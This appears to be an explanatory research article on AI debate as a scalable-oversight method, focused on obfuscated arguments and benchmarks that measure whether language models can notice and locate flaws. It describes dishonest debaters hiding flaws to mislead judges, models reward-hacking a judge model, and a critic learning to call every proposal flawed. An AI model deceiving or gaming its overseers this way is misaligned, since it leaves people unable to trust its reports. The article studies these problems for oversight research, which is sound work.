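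Jacob Pfau, a researcher in the discussion, asked why she thought so. He guessed that she might already have known the problem affects only completeness, in which case he thought most other people should still change their views, or that she might think the proof that a good strategy exists for Bob was too weak to matter in practice.

Barnes confirmed the first guess. A judge could always have kept dishonest debaters from winning by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The problem she and Christiano described in 2020 was to tell obfuscated arguments apart from a certain class of honest ones, and she didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in their post. The same objection applies to the 2026 protocol, because its sensitivity check treats an honest conjunction of 1,000 steps the same as an obfuscated one.

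She saw two kinds of hope. The first is that the problem rarely comes up in practice. Obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct for arbitrary claims, and she thought it plausible that her own general recipe for them fails under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organized. Or there may usually be a compact and stable honest argument for anything the debaters know. She thought exceptions were easy to find, such as translating a language learned without any parallel texts, but that they might be rare. She also wondered whether the honest debaters in her experiments had used the wrong tactics, and could have found more stable arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

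The second is a protocol that checks whether the debaters *would* be able to find a flaw if there were one. That would let honest arguments win even when they are long and fragile, provided the debaters have a faster way of seeing which part is wrong. In the factoring debate, their mathematical concepts let them quickly judge a proposed lemma in the theory behind the compositeness test. They have no similar way to find an error in the list of intervals, and neither protocol tests for this difference.

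Another reader asked for an example of a claim without a stable argument. Barnes answered that compactness matters as well as stability, because the two trade off, and that the important thing is how quickly the judge gets evidence about who is lying as the debate moves through the tree. She read the 2025 definition as requiring that the error in a claim be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims, which excludes any proof that needs all its steps. The corrected condition is looser because it lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each level, but a long conjunction still fails it unless the judge can handle a ρ as large as the number of steps.

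Irving added a third requirement, that Alice must know the right answer to every subclaim she uses. Without it, one could rewrite almost any problem in an algebraic form that spreads each answer over a huge number of related values. The argument would then count as stable, because there would be plenty of evidence for every claim, but no debater could work out the values. An honest debater therefore needs an argument that is stable, short enough, and made only of claims it can answer. Nobody has shown how often such arguments exist for the questions people would want to ask.

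## Does the gap appear in real debates and in current AI models?

The gap seems to appear in both, but nobody has measured the form that would make a debate fail. People debating physics questions in 2020 made false arguments whose flaws seemed very hard to find, but no one systematically tested the arguments on other experts. Current AI models often recognize that an argument is wrong and then point to the wrong step. But in most of those tests, a person had already found the error, so a careful enough reader could too.

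### Physics debates between people

In the experiments that Barnes and Christiano described in 2020, people played the part of AI models. These debaters knew more physics than the judges, who were online workers. Barnes told Filan that the workers came from Mechanical Turk, but the written account names a service called Positly.

The early judgments were poor, partly because the workers weren't paying attention, so the team started to screen them. To become judges, workers had to answer all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and miss at least one question on a physics quiz. The quiz was much easier than the debate problems, so anyone who missed a question was unlikely to solve those problems alone. The team also appointed a "question-definer", who answered debaters' questions about what a problem meant but never saw the debate.

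The post links to three dishonest argument trees, about melting icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The team built them by choosing subclaims that are about 50% likely to be true. One tree supports the answer "It speeds up" with two subquestions, both answered "yes". Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaws except to look at every node, and at the early splits they couldn't tell which half contained the mistake.

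A much smaller argument of this kind (not one of the published trees) concerns a ball that circles a pole while its string winds up. A debater who wants to show that the ball speeds up can make two claims:

1. The ball's angular momentum, roughly its mass times its speed times its distance from the pole, stays the same.
2. If it does, the ball must speed up as the string gets shorter.

The ball actually keeps its speed, because the string always pulls at right angles to the ball's motion. An opponent who knows this also knows that one of the two claims is false. The first claim is false, because the string leaves the pole at its edge and so doesn't pull towards the pole's centre. A physicist would find this in a minute with only two claims, but in a large tree the opponent would have to check every node.

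Honest trees were also large. Besides the unfinished tree with around 30 nodes, the tree for the iceberg problem had more than 20, and only one of its branches had reached a leaf. The honest side would probably have lost if the judge had looked at one particular node, because that part of the argument needed rebuilding to cover gravity and the buoyancy of water and air.

The largest disagreement at any leaf of the honest trees was between about 100% and 96%. Suppose the honest debater gives a leaf 99.9%, the opponent gives it 96%, and the judge scores them by the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome. The honest debater gains 0.04 points if the leaf is true and loses 3.7 if it is false, so a judge would have to be about 98.9% sure that the leaf is true to expect the honest debater to gain points. Yet if the argument needs thirty independent leaves like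 this one, the opponent is claiming that the whole argument has only a 29% chance of being right.

The post doesn't report win rates or the number of debates. When a reader asked whether the team had tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the arguments, Barnes replied, "Not systematically". She added that people may not be naturally good at this strategy even if AI models could use it. She told Filan that the team had thought of a number of such arguments and "eyeballed" them, but "we haven't robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works.

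That leaves the judgment of the people who built the trees. They may well be right, but someone who wrote an argument to be confusing isn't the best judge of how long a fresh expert would need to see through it. The team also found examples of the tactic in free-text debates, but it was less clearly useful there, because a dishonest debater can simply be evasive or deliberately misread the other side.

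### Scoring detection and location separately

Measuring the gap in AI models requires scoring, on the same arguments, both whether a model notices that something is wrong and whether it names the right step. *ProcessBench* (2024), an early benchmark, gave models maths problems with worked solutions and asked for the earliest wrong step in each, or −1 if every step was correct. It asked for the earliest because a later step may follow correctly from an earlier error. Its single score combined accuracy on flawed and correct solutions, so it didn't distinguish a model that missed an error from one that put it in the wrong place.

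For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems. Human experts marked all 1,860 steps, which took over 500 hours, and models then marked the same steps. The two sets of marks can be compared to determine both whether a model was right about a solution containing an error and whether the first step it rejected was the first wrong one.

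The scores are balanced accuracies, the average of a model's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones. A model that accepted every solution would score 50. GPT-5 scored 89.7 for noticing errors and 76.7 for locating them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.7 and 66.1.

Correct solutions count the same way in both scores, so the difference comes only from the flawed ones. Since these count for half of the average, GPT-5's loss of 13 points means it rejected about 26% of the flawed solutions but picked the wrong step as the first error. The figure is about 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

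More recent results for proofs show a similar pattern. *FaithSieve* (2026) tests a method that supports a model's verdict on a proof with formal evidence. With GPT-5.4, the method gave the right verdict on 328 of 350 olympiad proofs. It recognized 189 of the 197 flawed proofs but put the first error in the wrong place in 43 of them, which made up most of its mistakes. The method helped mainly by rejecting fewer correct proofs, 14 compared with 33 when GPT-5.4 judged them directly.

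Giving a model outside evidence that a solution is wrong comes closest to the position of the honest debater. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) compares models that look for errors in worked solutions with and without the answer to the problem. These are the results for 107 flawed solutions:

| What the model did | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the error | 38% | 17% |
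| Named a step before the first error | 15% | 11% |
| Named the right step | 26% | 38% |
| Named a step after the first error | 21% | 35% |

When given the answer, the models noticed far more errors. But when they flagged a solution, they named the right step 45% of the time, compared with 42% without the answer. Only a little over half of the additional flags named the right step, and flags that came too late became much more common. In a third condition of the same experiment, models named the right step 42% of the time overall. The improvements remained after correcting for lucky guesses.

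Flagging an error too late is understandable, because the error can look harmless until a later step goes wrong. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) distinguishes the step where an error becomes visible from the step that introduced it. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) includes a warning about this difference in a prompt for models that search their own failed solutions. The prompt also includes the argument that a false conclusion implies a flaw: the answer is incorrect, "therefore at least one step contains an error". The model then has to choose one step.

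The size of the gap depends on the subject. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) gave GPT-4o 33 flawed descriptions of study designs. The model noticed 73–76% of the flaws and located 64–70%. It was much worse at noticing flaws when a description left something out than when it contained bad evidence, which suggests that missing steps are harder to spot than wrong ones.

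The gap can also go the other way, when a model can locate an error but can't recognize a text that has none. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested fifteen models on pairs of medical notes, one with an error and one without. Many models claimed that both notes had errors. Yet on one dataset, they cited the sentence with the real error 69% of the time, compared with 12.6% for a random choice.

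In *Solver to System* (2026), models looked for a mismatch between a scientific simulation's code, its mathematics and its description. Newer Qwen models were better at naming the corrupted part once they had noticed a mismatch, but they did not raise fewer false alarms. So a model can get better at locating a flaw without getting better at judging whether there is one.

### Finding the decisive step in a failed task

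Sometimes the failure is obvious and a model only has to find its cause. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 logs from teams of AI agents that had failed to answer a question. Three experts marked the decisive error in each log, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. GPT-4o then had to name the agent responsible and the step where the error occurred. Its best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, but its best for naming the step was right only 14.2% of the time.

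They tried three methods:

- The model reads the whole log and names the step.
- The model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it thinks is a mistake.
- The model says whether the mistake is in the first or second half of the log, then repeats this on the half it chose.

The third method works through the log the way an honest debater works down an argument tree. On logs from a carefully hand-built team of agents, it found the right step 6.9% of the time, while choosing a step at random would succeed 4.2% of the time. A random guess succeeds that often on a log of 24 steps, which takes between four and five halvings to narrow down to one step. To reach 6.9%, the model would have to choose the correct half only about 56% of the time, little better than a coin toss.

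For the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods were close to zero. Later systems have done considerably better on the same logs. *FALAT* (2026) reports results for a method that follows the dependencies between steps, and also for Claude Sonnet 4 on its own. The next table compares them with the proof results:

| Arguments or logs | System | Notices an error | Also names the right step | Baseline for naming the step |
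|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 olympiad solutions | GPT-5 | 89.7 | 76.7 | 50 (accept everything) |
| 200 olympiad solutions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7 | 66.1 | 50 (accept everything) |
| 350 olympiad proofs | GPT-5.4 with *FaithSieve* | 93.7% | 81.4% | 43.7% (accept everything) |
| 126 logs of automatically generated teams | GPT-4o, best method | given | 25.5% | 19.1% (random step) |
| 126 logs of automatically generated teams | Claude Sonnet 4 | given | 38.8% | 19.1% (random step) |
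| 126 logs of automatically generated teams | *FALAT* | given | 46.0% | 19.1% (random step) |
| 58 logs of a hand-built team | GPT-4o, best method | given | 8.8% | 4.2% (random step) |
| 58 logs of a hand-built team | Claude Sonnet 4 | given | 18.9% | 4.2% (random step) |
| 58 logs of a hand-built team | *FALAT* | given | 29.1% | 4.2% (random step) |

The scores for proofs include correct proofs that the model accepted, so they aren't comparable with the scores for logs.

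Random guessing may also be too weak a baseline. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) argues that the main distortion in these tests is the position of the labelled step. If decisive errors tend to come early, for example, a program that always names an early step will beat random guessing without reading anything. The paper therefore reports accuracy as the gain over a baseline that uses only position.

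The labels are uncertain. The three experts in the study by Zhang and colleagues spent 84 hours on the logs, about 27 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, it was often just as reasonable to call either of two neighbouring steps the first error. On the 19 solutions where two annotations and the final label agreed, models without the answer named the right step 38% of the time, compared with 26%. *AgentAtlas* (2026) suggests that many near misses in its test reflect a difference in convention, because some models name the point where an error shows up, while the labels mark the decision that caused it.

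Planting errors avoids this uncertainty. *ReCast* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, with 12,326 failed runs. Its designers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept only those that then failed. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because models already locate nearly all the errors in them. That rate is far above 14.2%, although an inserted error may also be easier to spot than one an agent made itself.

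### Hidden flaws and missed flaws

A model can fail to locate a flaw because the flaw is hard to find in principle, like a false interval in the argument that RSA-2048 is prime, or because the model overlooked something a careful reader would see. Only the first case involves an obfuscated argument. Most of the results above seem to be of the second kind, which should become less common as models improve.

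When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of the open model gpt-oss-120B from low to high, its score for marking individual steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote over many quick attempts by a smaller model made almost no difference. These results fit flaws that can be found by reading more closely. Reading each leaf more closely would barely help a debater find one false leaf among a million, because the difficulty is the number of leaves.

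Scores also depended on how the question was asked. When models had to name the first wrong step directly, without marking every step, GPT-5's score on the same errors fell from 76.7 to 70.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 66.1 to 52.5.

The errors that models missed also tend to look ordinary. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equation for a single input and then treated it as true in general. Human experts noticed the error, but an open model checking the solution accepted the step. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 made few errors of reasoning or structure in its own proofs but overlooked many such errors when it checked other proofs, although it presumably had the knowledge to recognize them.

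The design of the benchmarks also makes hidden flaws unlikely, because experts have to find an error before they can label it. If they can't find the flaw in a solution, they will mark the solution as correct or leave it out. The benchmarks therefore select for flaws that people can find in the time they have. For *Hard2Verify*, the experts also had official solutions to compare with, which an honest debater may not have.

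Inserted errors don't have this limitation, because the person who plants one knows where it is even if nobody else could find it. In principle, one could use them to build a benchmark of obfuscated arguments. But models have nearly mastered the single-agent part of Who&When Pro, so they can clearly find that kind of error. Its multi-agent runs are harder, perhaps because the flaws are hidden or just because the logs are long and confusing.

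Agent logs also differ from obfuscated arguments in how many errors they contain. *CatchBench* (2026) describes 148 agent logs in which people found 841 errors, or about 5.7 per log, so someone looking for any error has several chances to find one. An obfuscated argument may contain only one error.

These benchmarks therefore provide no evidence about flaws that are hard to find in principle. That evidence still comes from theory, such as the proof that naming the false interval amounts to factoring, and from Barnes and Christiano's impression of their own trees.

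### Debates between language models

Experiments in which language models debate each other have produced some encouraging results, but they mostly don't address this gap. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed. Debate led to better results on code, logic and maths problems, but only if the weaker model acting as judge was above a certain level of ability.

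Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* looks at training instead. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model learns from another model's judgments. Researchers trained models on maths problems whose answers they could check. When a judge model rewarded a single model directly, that model's reward kept rising, but its real accuracy peaked early and then fell. Training with debate reduced this problem.

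These results cover how often the final answers are right and whether a model learns to please its judge. An obfuscated argument would show up in them only as a lost debate, the same as one the honest side lost by arguing badly. Distinguishing the two would require recording whether the losing side knew its opponent was wrong and whether it could have found the false step with the computing power it had.

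A dishonest debater can also win without hiding anything, by claiming that there is a flaw somewhere without identifying it. If a critic is rewarded whenever the judge rejects a proposal, it can learn to call every proposal flawed, and a weak judge may believe it.

The experiment closest to the theory is in *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026). Guan and Hou trained language models on a version of prover-estimator debate, in which one model splits a claim into subclaims and the other assigns them probabilities. The models debated multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. The debaters were small Llama models, most with about a billion parameters and the largest with eight billion. Stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human who checks the last subclaim.

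Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its probabilities didn't steadily improve, even though training corrected them directly. The prover's average reward stayed negative or close to zero, and it behaved much like the untrained model. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, although it had the passage to read.

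Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory don't automatically produce good behaviour under reinforcement learning, and they describe the failure as structural, not a matter of scale. Their experiment doesn't really establish that the failure is structural. They list the small models and limited computing power among the likely causes, and larger models, which can write coherent subclaims, might learn from the same rewards. The theory also assumes that the subclaims support the claim and that the estimator plays well, and neither was true in their experiment.

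The experiment also couldn't have shown whether the protocol prevents obfuscation. Guan and Hou kept the trees shallow and used few subclaims to save computing power. With a shallow tree, a judge could check every leaf, so a dishonest debater couldn't hide a flaw. Guan and Hou didn't build a set of arguments with hidden flaws or measure whether any arose. They propose running such a test only after training works in ordinary debates.
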